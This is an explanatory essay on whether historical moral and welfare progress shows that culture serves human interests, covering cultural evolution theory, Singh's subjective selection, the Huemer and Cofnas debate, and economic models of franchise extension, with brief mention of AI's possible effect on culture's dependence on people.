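# Whether long-run moral and welfare progress shows that culture tracks human interests

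## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

Over the last few centuries, governments outlawed slavery and extended legal rights to groups that had never held them, people came to live longer and, on some measures, violence fell. Beliefs, norms and customs also changed a great deal. Because life improved while culture was changing, it is easy to infer that culture tends to serve the people who live by it.

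The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* traces the belief in long-run progress to the Enlightenment, when the French writers Turgot and Condorcet argued that scientific discovery and political freedom reinforce each other and improve human life in the long run, despite wars and errors. Hegel went further and argued that progress toward freedom is a law of history. Few philosophers now defend any such law. Most current defenders of progress make the much more modest claim that progress is possible, has no fixed destination, and happens in particular places and parts of life, with reversals.

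Even the modest version goes beyond a past trend to a tendency, which also bears on what would have happened in other circumstances and what will happen next. Culture tracks human interests if it moves, and not by accident, toward what makes its carriers' lives go better. The same trend can support different conclusions. The philosopher Michael Huemer starts from a similar record of declining torture, murder, war, slavery and colonial rule, and concludes that liberal moral values are true, because their truth would best explain why so many societies moved toward them. Both arguments are inferences from a direction of change to something that pulls in that direction, and every rival explanation that fits the record as well weakens them.

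### How culture evolves

Cultural evolution is change in the beliefs, norms, values and practices of a population through copying, modification and differential spread. The word "evolution" misleads people into expecting progress. Mesoudi (2024) recounts in *Cultural Evolution* that early twentieth-century social scientists turned away from evolutionary ideas partly because they wrongly took them to mean inevitable progress through fixed stages. The modern theory, which dates from the 1980s, does not imply inevitable progress or fixed stages.

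A cultural variant is a belief, norm or practice that competes with others for adoption. Two families' recipes for sponge cake, for example, are variants. Variants spread by copying, and people copy selectively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) describes a newcomer to an unfamiliar country who copies the majority by eating what the locals eat, and so avoids poisoning without having to test the plants. People also copy the prestigious, sometimes well outside the field that earned them their prestige. In Fiji, researchers found that people with a reputation for growing yams were more likely to be asked for advice about fishing.

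Selection among individuals happens when people keep some variants and drop others, so a variant can disappear without anyone dying. For example, a home cook learns dozens of recipes, gives up the fussy and bland ones after a try or two, and cooks the remaining few for decades.

Group selection is slower and harsher. A variant can spread because the groups that hold it outlast or outgrow other groups, or because other groups imitate them. Darwin imagined two competing tribes and expected the one with more courageous and loyal members to win. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* (2017) considers the "gangs" of lobster fishers who share a stretch of coast. Gangs can copy the radio antennas they see on each other's boats. A good bookkeeping system isn't visible from the water, but it could still spread if gangs without one tend to fold while gangs with one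 expand. Group selection requires groups to stay different even though people move between them. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, describes how conformity and the punishment of rule-breakers can maintain these differences.

Some philosophers doubt that selection explains much of cultural change. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* summarises Kim Sterelny's objection that people learn from many others at once and from their surroundings, so a custom has no clear parent and selection has little to act on. Elliott Sober objects that calling a fashion a "fit" variant does not explain why people took to it, and that the explanation will probably come from ordinary psychology.

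Sober's worry matters a good deal for the claim that culture serves people, because "fit" only means good at spreading. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* defines cultural fitness as influence over what is in the next generation's minds, which need not depend on how many children anyone has. Micheletti (2020), in *Modelling cultural selection on biological fitness*, likewise distinguishes selection of customs for their effect on survival and reproduction from selection of customs for their ability to win adopters. According to *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science*, some variants can spread through a population like a virus, whatever their effect on the host's well-being. So the theory of cultural evolution does not establish the optimistic conclusion by itself. That conclusion also requires an account of what does the selecting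 and why that should favour people.

### Welfare, adaptive success and moral improvement

The claim that things got better can mean that welfare rose, that customs became more adaptive, or that morality improved. Welfare is how well people's lives go for them, usually measured by health, lifespan, security, freedom, material living standards and reported satisfaction. A custom is adaptive if it promotes the survival and reproduction of a person, group or lineage. Moral improvement concerns how people treat others and what they believe they owe to others.

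Welfare and adaptive success often go together. In many parts of Latin America, cooks traditionally boil dried maize with limestone or ash. The alkaline water lets the body absorb more niacin, which prevents pellagra, a disease common among people who live mainly on maize. *History as evolution* (Nunn 2021) uses the practice as an example of a custom that helps people who do not know why it helps.

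Adaptiveness and welfare can also diverge, in either direction. Barrett and Armstrong (2023), in *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand*, give the example of revenge. Where everyone else avenges insults, a person who refuses may fare even worse than one who joins in, so the practice is adaptive for each individual even though the whole community would prefer to end it. Small families are the opposite case. *Social Transmission and the Spread of Modern Contraception in Rural Ethiopia* describes how fertility fell as societies gained in wealth and well-being, which looks maladaptive in reproductive terms. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* treats it as unresolved whether low fertility is adaptive after all. Either way, a couple with two children and a comfortable old age have done well by the standard of welfare.

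There is a further complication. Copying can pay each person who does it and leave the population no better off. Nunn sets out a small model, due to Rogers (1988), in which this happens. In every generation each person picks one of two actions. The action that suits the current environment pays β, and the wrong one loses β. Learners spend κ to find out which is right, so they earn β − κ. Copiers spend nothing and do what some randomly chosen member of the previous generation did. In each generation there is a probability Δ of a shock, after which either action is equally likely to be the right one. If x is the share of copiers, a copier can expect

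β(1 − x)(1 − Δ) / (1 − x(1 − Δ)).

This falls as x rises, because copiers more often copy other copiers, whose information is stale. Suppose β = 10, κ = 4 and Δ = 0.1. Learners earn 6. A lone copier among learners earns 9, so copying spreads until five-sixths of the population are copiers, when copiers also earn 6. Everyone then earns the same as they would have if no one copied.

The result changes once people can improve on what they copy. In a later version by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, copiers start from the previous generation's practice and adjust it a little, and the average payoff rises with the share of copiers because these improvements accumulate. It is less clear what accumulates outside the model. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, observe that nearly every definition of cumulative culture requires "improvement", and that theorists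 have said too little about what counts as improvement. A spear-thrower is easy to classify as an improvement because it brings in more food, but it is much harder to say what would make a legal code or a religion an improvement.

Reported satisfaction needs particular care as a measure because culture shapes what people want. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that people may not notice when a culture drifts away from their interests, because their wants have drifted with it. This is a reason to look at lifespan, health and freedom as well as reported satisfaction.

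In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell distinguish moral progress from change that is merely good from a moral point of view. Deaths from infectious disease, for example, have fallen enormously over the last century. If the whole fall had come from a natural change in the environment that wiped out the germs, it would still have been good because it reduced suffering, but it would be odd to call it moral progress, because nobody's morals would have had anything to do with it. In the most demanding sense, moral progress requires people to use or improve their moral capacities. They may acquire a better concept, as when "sexual harassment" gave victims a name for a wrong. They may also come to condemn what they used to allow, such as duelling or footbinding, or to allow what they used to condemn, such as interracial marriage.

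In 212 the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to free adult men throughout the empire. Some historians suspect that he wanted to raise taxes, recruit soldiers and keep the provinces quiet. If so, Buchanan and Powell would call the edict moral progress only in a weaker sense that allows for selfish motives.

Brownstein and Kelly, in a review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, find the demanding sense too intellectual. They see no reason to count only social changes produced by explicit moral reasoning, and they think reasoning is one cause among many even in the leading examples. They may well be right about how to use the term, but the distinction still matters because evidence of one kind of improvement is poor evidence of the other. Longer lives do not show that people became more just, and wider moral concern may have come with losses in welfare. Brownstein and Kelly suspect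 that the nation-states and global markets under which concern for strangers grew also weakened the close communities on which much happiness depends.

A sceptic about morality can still consider the claim about welfare. Jesse Prinz, a relativist, denies that one set of values can be morally better than another, but he allows that the abolition of slavery might be an "extramoral" improvement, for instance in well-being or social stability.

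### Four conditions

A rise in some measure of welfare or moral conduct shows that culture tracks human interests only if four things are true.

1. The trend is real, over a period that nobody chose for the answer it gives.
2. Culture caused it.
3. The cause favours human interests, and did not merely coincide with them for a time.
4. The cause will persist.

The first condition can be met when the others are not, as an invented example shows. Parish records show deaths from a marsh fever falling steadily for a hundred years. The records are reliable and the period wasn't cherry-picked, so the trend is real. But the deaths fell because a long run of dry summers killed off the mosquitoes. Culture didn't cause the decline, dry weather has no bias toward human health, and wet summers may return and bring the fever back.

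In another version of the story, the villagers drained the marsh because they wanted more land for wheat. A human practice still caused the fall in deaths, but only as a by-product. If rice had paid better than wheat, the same desire for profit would have led them to keep the fields flooded, and the mosquitoes would have kept breeding. This case therefore meets the second condition but not the third.

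In another version of the example, a landowner pays for the drainage because he needs healthy labourers at harvest. His motive is selfish, but it reliably favours the labourers' health until he buys a harvesting machine and no longer needs them. The first three conditions hold for a century, but the fourth fails. The record begins to support the optimistic claim in full only if the villagers themselves saw that fever came from the marsh and had the means to keep it drained.

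All four versions would produce the same death records. Telling them apart requires cases where the suspected cause and people's interests diverged, such as a parish where the land was worthless or one where the landowner had no use for labour. If those parishes were drained too, the villagers' own concern for their health is the more likely explanation.

The first condition is hard to meet. Anyone who picks the dates and the measures risks writing Whig history, which presents the past as steady progress toward the present and judges it by present values. Buchanan and Powell add that judgements about single practices are local. A real gain in one practice can coexist with losses elsewhere, and there may be no common scale for weighing them.

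As for the fourth, a long run of success shows only that something worked under the conditions of the time. Nunn's example is the newly hatched sea turtle, which crawls toward the brightest light. On a dark beach that was the moon on the water, but beside a lit road it is the traffic. Beliefs can become outdated in the same way. Nunn cites a study of five rich countries in which Americans were by far the most optimistic about social mobility, although their country had the least of it. Nunn guesses that the optimism dates from the nineteenth century, when it was accurate. Barrett and Armstrong criticize a "Panglossian tendency" in some writing on climate change, which assumes that cultural adaptability will save people because it has saved them before. In their view, nothing in cultural evolution itself guarantees well-being.

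### Three families of views

Writers who agree that life improved still disagree about why. One view is that people can tell well enough which customs help them, and they keep those. Another is that culture served people because it depended on them, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) fear in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI will end that dependence. A third group of views attributes moral change to drift or to favourable circumstances. On Buchanan and Powell's theory, for example, concern for outsiders tends to widen when people are physically safe.

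The choice explanation requires all four conditions to hold. Someone who accepts the dependence explanation can grant the first three but doubt the fourth, because a morality that depends on safety lasts only as long as the safety does. The drift explanation rules out the third, because norms that change for reasons unrelated to welfare can align with welfare only by chance.

These explanations fit much of the same past but predict different futures, which matters in practice now that machines help make culture. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes AI systems generating new cultural material, passing it on, and affecting which of it catches on, so that they take part in every stage of cultural evolution. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, expect evolutionary dynamics without precedent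 in human history. If people's own choices produced the improvement, future improvement depends heavily on whether people keep making those choices. If culture served people because it could not spread without them, a culture that machines can carry has lost that constraint, however good its record. If moral concern grew because life became safe, its future depends largely on whether AI leaves ordinary people secure.

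## The view that people choose culture that serves them

A custom lasts only as long as people keep it going, whether by telling a story or by bringing their quarrels to a village court. People also notice when a custom burdens them, so it would be odd if they kept it up for centuries and got nothing in return. Singh (2025) builds a theory of culture on this idea in *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold*. The theory can serve as a starting point for the view that culture tracks human interests, although Singh, an anthropologist, does not go that far.

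### How subjective selection works

Subjective selection is the process by which people keep cultural variants that they perceive as serving their goals. For example, a parent who wants a baby to stop crying hums a tune and judges the result. Soothing the baby serves the larger goal of raising the child, which evolved by natural selection, as did the desire for food, status and security. People may judge by habit, keeping a rough running score of how well something has worked before, or by planning, using their beliefs about causes to guess how well something new would work. If the humming seems to help, the parent hums again the next night and perhaps leaves out the loud part. A neighbour hears the tune and tries it too. Over many nights, as more people repeat and adjust the tune, it becomes a soft, slow lullaby that no single person designed.

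Parents everywhere have this problem, and babies respond in much the same way, so unconnected societies develop similar songs. In experiments across 48 countries, listeners could recognise foreign lullabies from the recording alone. Singh uses the same reasoning to explain why nearly every society has dance music, hero stories, healers who deal with spirits, and procedures for settling wrongs.

Experiments give decent support for the basic process. Researchers ask volunteers to build a paper plane that flies far, or a basket that holds a lot of rice, and then to pass their attempts on to the next volunteers. The planes and baskets get better along the chain because people try changes and keep the ones that work. In one experiment, volunteers made a wheel roll faster down a track without understanding why their changes helped. Outside the laboratory, the sociologist Everett Rogers reviewed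 a large literature on how innovations spread. He concluded that their spread depends mostly on people's own judgement of whether the new thing is better than the old one, whether it fits what they already do, and how easily they can understand it, try it out and see its results.

Subjective selection is also faster than the replacement of one group by another. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated from the rate at which groups died out in New Guinea that a single beneficial custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Most of the changes at issue here happened much faster. Imitation between groups is faster too, but Singh points out that people who imitate a neighbouring group because its customs look useful are already doing subjective selection.

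Social institutions are the most encouraging case, because those that seem useful often are. In northern Somalia, groups of up to several thousand people paid compensation together after a killing. Each member's share could be tiny, so the payment did little to deter the next killing. But the victim's side would accept it in place of revenge, and it ended the immediate enmity between the two lineages. People seem to have created this system because they wanted a way out of mutual revenge.

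### From what seems useful to what is useful

An earlier statement of the theory, by Singh (2022), in *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture*, describes people crafting culture into "increasingly effective-seeming forms". "Seeming" is the important word. The theory is neutral about whether a custom benefits anyone. To get from it to the claim that culture tracks human interests, one has to add three premises:

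1. What seems to serve people's goals usually does serve them.
2. Reaching their goals usually makes people's lives go better.
3. The people who do the choosing are the people who live with the result.

People can easily judge whether a spear works, because the deer either falls or runs away. They are much worse at judging whether medicine or weather magic works. In Song dynasty China, people used lizards in rain magic because lizards look like dragons, which had long been associated with rain. One review found shamans, who enter trances or other unusual states to heal and foretell the future, in 29 of 33 hunter-gatherer societies. Singh finds plenty of evidence that their clients think the ceremonies work, but little evidence that they do. Boiling water and washing hands often failed to catch on, although both prevent disease. Their benefits come late and irregularly. A family that boils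 its water will still sometimes fall ill, while neighbors who drink from the river may stay well.

This is a problem for the optimist, because longer life is a large part of the progress that needs explaining, and people are bad at judging the causes of disease from everyday observation. The best reply is that people can also adopt better ways of judging. Their beliefs about causes are part of culture too, and a town that counts its deaths can find patterns that no single household could notice. That seems right, but it means that progress in health depends on a few unusual customs of measurement and testing, which most societies lacked for most of history.

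The premise about goals also has exceptions. Pleasure normally rewards people for doing things that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but people can learn to produce it without those benefits. Singh gives cheesecake and pornography as examples. Highly addictive digital interfaces also fit this pattern. Designers keep the versions that hold people's attention, and users keep coming back whether or not this improves their lives.

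Goals also change. *Subjective selection needs socially transmitted goals and culturally evolving problems*, one of the responses to Singh, argues that people build their goals together, largely through language, and pass them on like the rest of culture. If so, goals are no more fixed a standard than reported satisfaction. A defender of tracking can answer that the deepest goals change little. People dislike hunger and being beaten without having to learn to, even though they do learn to want a particular kind of wedding.

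A cultural practice may also harm people other than those who chose it. In 1957 young Mexican American inmates at the Deuel Vocational Institution in California formed a gang to defend themselves against other inmates. Until then inmates had belonged to loose, overlapping cliques, but membership of the new gang was exclusive and for life. The gang came to dominate the prison and robbed inmates who had no gang, and inmates across the state formed similar gangs to compete. Singh rightly presents this as a case of people designing an institution to serve their goals. Each inmate who joined a gang probably made a sensible choice, but it is much less clear that inmates as a whole were better off than they had been with the cliques.

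Commentators on the article pressed this point and asked for much more attention to power and influence. Singh acknowledged the demand in a reply published with the commentaries in July 2026, and attributed many of the disputes to larger disagreements about how to study culture. He had already allowed in the article that social institutions depend on how far the parties' interests overlap and how much power each has. This is a large concession here, because an institution can serve the goals of the powerful very well at others' expense, as a slave plantation did for the planter.

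### Whether people also learn morally

Subjective selection, in which people choose customs that serve them, seems to explain some historical changes poorly. Another commentator cites the extension of moral status to more and more beings and the decline of cruel punishment. Someone who only wanted useful customs for himself and his own group would have little reason to support either. The commentator thinks people sometimes feel for outsiders, reconsider what they had taken for granted, and build institutions that support the new standard. If so, the case that culture tracks human interests must include moral learning as well as subjective selection.

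The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which is mainly about a long decline in violence. In his account, effective governments stopped people from raiding and feuding. Commerce made other people worth more alive, since countries that trade have less to gain and more to lose by fighting. Reading, travel and mixing with strangers widened people's sympathies. Pinker also credits moral improvement partly to "a rise in the quality of everyone's thinking", and cites the steady increase in intelligence test scores over the twentieth century.

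The claim about reasoning is the weakest of these. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) examines the evidence that moral reasoning causes moral progress directly, by large numbers of people reasoning their way to better beliefs. It focuses on Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell's theory that people notice when they treat similar cases differently and correct the inconsistency. Kumar and Campbell cite experiments with trolley problems, in which respondents judge whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five. Respondents who first judged a case of killing by direct physical contact were more likely to give the same rating to a case where the death was a side effect. Kumar and Campbell take this as a sign that people were making their judgements consistent.

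Even if that is what happened, the effect was small. In one experiment, seeing the contact case first moved the average rating of the other case by half a point on a seven-point scale. Deciding that slavery is wrong would take a much larger change. Small shifts might add up over years of reflection, but Rehren and Blunden know of no study that follows the same people long enough to find out.

It is also hard to show that reasoning caused historical changes, such as the fall in hostility to gay people in North America and Western Europe over the last half-century. One would need to know that the people who learned more about gay people were the ones who changed their moral views, and that they learned more before their views changed. One would also have to rule out common causes, such as rising prosperity, which could have made people both more curious and more tolerant, and show that reasoning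 itself made the difference. Psychologists have found that contact between groups reduces prejudice mainly by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by increasing knowledge about the other group. This evidence seems to support Pinker's appeal to sympathy more than his appeal to reason.

Rehren and Blunden conclude that nobody knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress, but they have not shown that it doesn't. They also set aside indirect causes. For example, a few people might reason their way to a new view, and everyone else might follow because of the law, social pressure, or the prestige of those who hold it.

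In *Moral Teleology*, the philosopher Hanno Sauer gives institutions a central role in moral progress. He argues that some mechanisms consistently drive societies toward moral improvement, without appealing to destiny. The right mechanisms, combined with the right institutions, create pressure for further gains. Institutions can also preserve gains. A legal ban on torture protects prisoners from guards who have never thought about the arguments against torture, and later reformers can start from the ban instead of winning it again.

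The obvious objection is that the twentieth century refuted this view. In "Trust the Process" (2025), Sauer quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote that the century's wars extinguished the expectation of steady moral progress. Sauer still defends identifying particular social changes as progress, against the critical theorist Rahel Jaeggi, who prefers to define progress as a learning process that blocks regression. Even if that defence succeeds, the larger theory is open to doubt. Institutions help explain why gains last, but they also preserve harmful practices, as slave codes did. The theory therefore needs a reason why societies would preserve gains more reliably than losses.

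### Huemer's argument and Cofnas's reply

Huemer thinks liberalism spread because people gradually came to recognise the same moral truths. He defines liberalism broadly, as a commitment to moral equality, respect for individual dignity and opposition to gratuitous coercion and violence. Biological evolution is far too slow to explain its spread. One could look for a separate cultural explanation of each reform, but then it would be a huge coincidence that they all went the same way.

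Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, replies that a simpler common cause is that most people have always disliked being bullied, robbed and killed. On this account, liberal norms within a group are very old. Every nomadic foraging society that anthropologists have observed forbids one man to give orders to another and requires hunters to share large game. Would-be bullies face a coalition of everyone else. When farming brought larger populations and armed rulers, such coalitions became much harder to form. Since then, people have resisted when they could, and one group's success has encouraged the next. Two years after the French revolutionaries issued their Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen, Olympe de Gouges answered with a declaration of the rights of woman. She was executed, and it took women many years to gain enough political influence to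 succeed.

Cofnas explains much of the decline in violence in the same way. The murder rate in the United States fell by about half after the 1990s. Americans had already opposed murder, but policing and other social controls improved. War can persist even when both sides want it to end, because neither trusts the other to keep a truce. A warrior of the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people known for fighting, told an anthropologist that his people were tired of killing but that the others were treacherous. In New Guinea, after the colonial government suppressed raiding, an Auyana man said he could go out to urinate in the morning without fear of being shot. Once life is calmer, people become more sensitive to cruelty and sympathise more readily with others, which extends liberal norms further.

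Moral realists, who believe there are objective moral facts, might answer that sympathy is how people perceive those facts. Cofnas responds that evolution explains sympathy well enough by itself, since sympathy helped our ancestors look after relatives and trade favours. His account explains the trend without appealing to moral facts, though it doesn't refute moral realism. The account would not pass the tests that Rehren and Blunden set for reasoning, because nobody has the data to separate self-interest from every other influence on these events. Cofnas also admits that the step from calmer lives to wider sympathy is hard to test directly.

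If people always wanted safety and respect, and changed their societies whenever they could, then their choices moved culture toward what makes their lives go better. This explanation supports the claim that culture tracks human interests, but it threatens Huemer's conclusion because it doesn't require moral truth.

But the qualifier "whenever they were able to" matters a lot. Cofnas says that when groups promote rival moral beliefs to suit themselves, the group with more social and political power wins. The Auyana man got his peace from a colonial government he had not chosen. Foreigners, who have no vote, still do rather badly. The United States spends less than one per cent of its federal budget on foreign aid, and in a 2017 survey 57 per cent of likely American voters thought that was too much. Self-interest explains this more easily than moral truth does, though someone who thinks moral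 truth drives the trend can say that people are still learning.

### What the historical record should show

If people choose the culture that serves them, societies with little contact should arrive at similar improvements, and people should return to those improvements after rulers suppress them. Drift would not produce these patterns. Progress should also come earlier where people can see the results for themselves than where the benefits are delayed or hidden, as with clean water. In those cases, it should come late, once someone finds a way to measure the benefits.

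If the view is right, customs should also shift in favour of a group soon after its members gain a say, and people should abandon harmful customs once nobody is forcing them to comply. Early farming is hard to reconcile with this view. Cofnas thinks the first farmers were probably worse off than foragers in many ways, and that farming societies spread by destroying or absorbing their neighbours. If so, culture moved against most people's interests for a very long time, and the view holds only where people have some power to refuse.

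The moral learning view makes a prediction that is easier to prove wrong. If sympathy or reasoning can drive reform independently of self-interest, some reforms should have succeeded even though powerful people lost a good deal and those who benefited could do nothing in return. Growing concern for animals, who cannot protest or vote, is some evidence of this, though people can express concern without giving up much. Better evidence would be a society that gave up a profitable practice for the sake of people it could safely have kept exploiting.

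## The view that culture served people because it depended on them

Like Singh, Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that customs need people to keep them going. A religion, for example, needs believers who live long enough to raise or convert new ones. Kulveit and colleagues differ from Singh in concluding that culture has served people tolerably well because, until now, it could not survive without them. If so, culture could end up serving people even if they did not choose their customs wisely.

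### Customs and their hosts

Kulveit and colleagues describe people as hosts of cultural variants, some of which help their hosts while others live off them like parasites. Craft skills, money and ways of settling disputes helped communities survive and grow, so more people passed them on. Other variants spread by coercion or by exploiting weaknesses in human psychology, but the harm they could do was limited because a custom that badly weakened a community tended to vanish when the community lost out to its neighbours. Similarly, natural selection depends on reproduction rather than comfort, but a starving or injured animal rarely reproduces, so animals evolved to feel pain when hurt and pleasure when they eat.

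People have also steered culture deliberately, by teaching children, criticising bad ideas and promoting particular values. Kulveit and colleagues count this as a further protection. But they suspect that, for governments, dependence on citizens may have mattered even more than elections.

They call the protection imperfect and write that cultural evolution "doesn't inherently optimize for human thriving". They add that ideologies and social structures have regularly arisen that sustained themselves and grew while harming people. They also say that present societies broadly give people what they want, but they do not mean that those societies are just.

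The claim is also hard to test. As they point out, nobody has ever seen a culture that could do without people, so the historical record has no comparison case. The next best evidence is how fast the supposed mechanisms work, and what happened in places where rulers needed their people more or less than usual.

### How fast groups replace one another

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used evidence from New Guinea, where clans often died out, to estimate that one custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread by group replacement. They calculated that 18 per cent of Mae Enga clans disappeared in each 25-year generation, according to Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle*. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* gives their figure for New Guinea's farming clans in general as 10 per cent.

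Even at these high death rates for clans, a custom spreads slowly. Suppose one clan in ten has a useful custom and no clan with the custom ever dies out. In each generation, 10 per cent of the other clans disappear and clans with the custom take their places. The custom then takes about 520 years to reach nine clans in ten, or about 280 at the Mae Enga rate. The real times would be longer, because clans with useful customs sometimes die out too. Britain, by contrast, widened the right to vote three times between 1832 and 1884 without a rival society replacing the British.

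Some customs do change at the slower pace. *Cultural Phylogenetics of the Tupi Language Family in Lowland South America* collects estimates for Austronesian, Bantu and Indo-European peoples, in which the median custom changed about 2.9 times in 10,000 years. Some of these customs, such as where couples live after marriage, may be unusually stable.

Even a faster process of this kind would favour whatever helps a clan win, which may not be good for its members. The anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt estimated that 35 per cent of Mae Enga men died from causes related to war. A custom that made young men fierce and short-lived could have spread widely there. Defeat was less deadly than the word "extinction" suggests, since survivors often joined the winners.

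A defender of the dependence view could appeal to imitation between groups, which is faster than group replacement, but that would borrow from the choice view. Group replacement may help explain why ruinous customs are rare over thousands of years, but it cannot explain the reforms of the last two centuries.

### Why the powerful would give away the vote

The political version of the view does not require whole societies to die out. It holds that people's rights depend on their leverage, which is their ability to harm rulers and institutions by withholding labour, taxes, military service, custom or consent. People have had this leverage because rulers have needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues note that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces.

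Being needed does not give people leverage if they cannot refuse. In Russia land was plentiful and labour was scarce, and the noblemen who served the tsar needed peasants to work their estates. Peasants who were free to leave could have held out for better terms. Because the nobles depended on them, the state restricted the peasants' movement more and more, until by the mid-17th century it had made serfdom a formal legal status, as Dower, Finkel and colleagues recount in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2017).

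Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) presents a well-known economic model of what happens when people can refuse. It addresses why a rich minority that controls the government would give the vote to a poor majority that will then tax it. In the model, a revolution can succeed only in some years, perhaps because of a slump or a lost war. Each year the elite see whether the threat is real. They then either extend the vote or keep power and set taxes themselves, and the poor decide whether to rebel. A revolution takes everything from the elite but also destroys part of the country's wealth, so both sides could gain from a deal. The obvious deal is for the elite to tax themselves and give the money to the poor, but the poor know that the elite will have no reason to keep paying once the danger passes.

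Some invented numbers may help. A poor family earns 10 a year. The heaviest workable tax would add 6, since a heavier one would drive wealth into activities that the state cannot tax. A revolution would give the family 14 a year for ever. Families value next year's income at nine-tenths of this year's. Let q be the chance that any given year brings a credible threat. In a year when the threat is real, the elite's best offer without the vote is worth as much to the family as a steady yearly income of

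16 − 5.4(1 − q).

The 5.4 is nine-tenths of the 6 that the family goes without in each quiet year. If threats come in one year out of ten, the offer is worth about 11.1, so the poor would rather rebel. If they have the vote, they can set the tax themselves every year and each family gets 16, which is better than revolution. The elite would prefer to pay only in dangerous years, but they cannot credibly promise to pay in quiet years too. The vote solves this because, in the model, nobody can take it back.

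The formula implies that if threats come in eight years out of ten, the elite's offer is worth about 14.9. The poor accept it, and the elite keep the vote to themselves. So a movement strong enough to be a nearly constant threat may win money but not power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe and built a welfare state in the nineteenth century, but did not become a real democracy until 1919. The exact conditions for this result are less settled than the basic logic. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018) amends the proposition that states the result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) is a comment on that correction.

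British history fits the basic logic quite well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1831 reform bill, opposed universal suffrage and told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Riots in Hyde Park preceded the reform of 1867. The vote also seems to have been worth having, since taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, and the rich bore a growing share. The wider evidence is more mixed. Aidt's *Democratization and the Size of Government* finds that government spending per head rose with the franchise in Western Europe between 1820 and 1913, but countries differed a good deal, and the link with tax revenue may not be causal.

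### Testing the threat of revolution

The threat of revolution is hard to measure because a ruler who makes concessions in time prevents the revolution that would have proved the threat was real. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, address this problem by looking at revolutions abroad. News from Paris or Berlin could frighten the king of Denmark and encourage his opponents. In March 1848 it did both, and he conceded reform to the crowd outside his palace.

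Aidt and Jensen recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and based their main estimates on the 16 largest, using samples of 12 and 21 countries. An additional revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75 per cent higher odds of a suffrage reform. These estimates allow for differences in income, schooling, urbanisation and war. Unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to account for the whole result.

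Ideas could have crossed borders along with the fear. To check, Aidt and Jensen used a list of 371 writers and public figures who had promoted liberal or radical ideas, and counted how many lived in each country or in exile from it. The link with foreign revolutions remained after they accounted for these people, whose number made no statistically significant difference. Counting people is a crude way to measure the influence of ideas, and Aidt and Jensen allow that the Enlightenment may also have played a part.

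Unrest at home seems to matter too. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues summarise a study of sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007, which found that riots caused by drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. They also estimate that without the Swing Riots, a rural uprising of 1830, pro-reform parties would not have won their majority in the 1831 British election.

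The economist Roger Congleton objects that European governments nearly always passed these reforms by ordinary constitutional means, often without a large revolt beforehand, and that many big demonstrations achieved nothing. The peaceful reforms mostly fit Acemoglu and Robinson's account, since elites who concede before a revolt will look like calm constitutional reformers. The failed demonstrations are harder for them to explain, though not every demonstration is a credible threat.

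The theory's oddest prediction, that groups who rebel more often get less representation, has been tested in Russia. In 1864 the government created local assemblies in 365 districts and fixed the number of seats for peasants in each. Dower and colleagues compared these seats with peasant unrest between 1851 and 1863. To isolate the effect of unrest, they used the part of it that past serfdom and religious divisions could predict. As the model implies, peasants got fewer seats in districts with more frequent unrest. The model also implies that unrest should have won more redistribution in districts without assemblies, because the elite there had nothing else to offer, but Dower and colleagues found the opposite when they looked at the growth of rural schools. They know of no existing model that fits both results. The result for seats fits poorly with the view that rights follow leverage, because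 the peasants who could cause the most trouble ended up with less say.

### Soldiers and oil

A ruler who needs a mass army has another reason to make concessions. Several scholars have argued that conscription and war brought democracy, and Aidt and Jensen find some evidence that war triggered suffrage reform. But war and the fear of revolution tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. Peasant unrest increased after Russia lost the Crimean War, and Dower and colleagues describe how Tsar Alexander II argued in 1856 that the state should abolish serfdom before the peasants did so themselves. Sweden stayed out of the First World War but democratised in 1918, after the Russian Revolution and large protests at home, which suggests that fear of revolution could lead rulers to democratise even without an army to reward.

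If rights depend on what rulers need, rights should be weaker where rulers can fund the government without taxing anyone. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which get most of their income from oil or other resources. People who pay no tax have less reason to take part in politics, and the government can spend its resource income on keeping the army and the upper classes loyal.

Statistical studies disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income. Such comparisons can mislead, because oil states may also differ from other countries in other ways. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that they did not become more authoritarian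 as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Oil money may do more to help autocrats refuse new rights than to help elected governments remove existing ones, but there is too little evidence to be confident of this.

### People with little leverage

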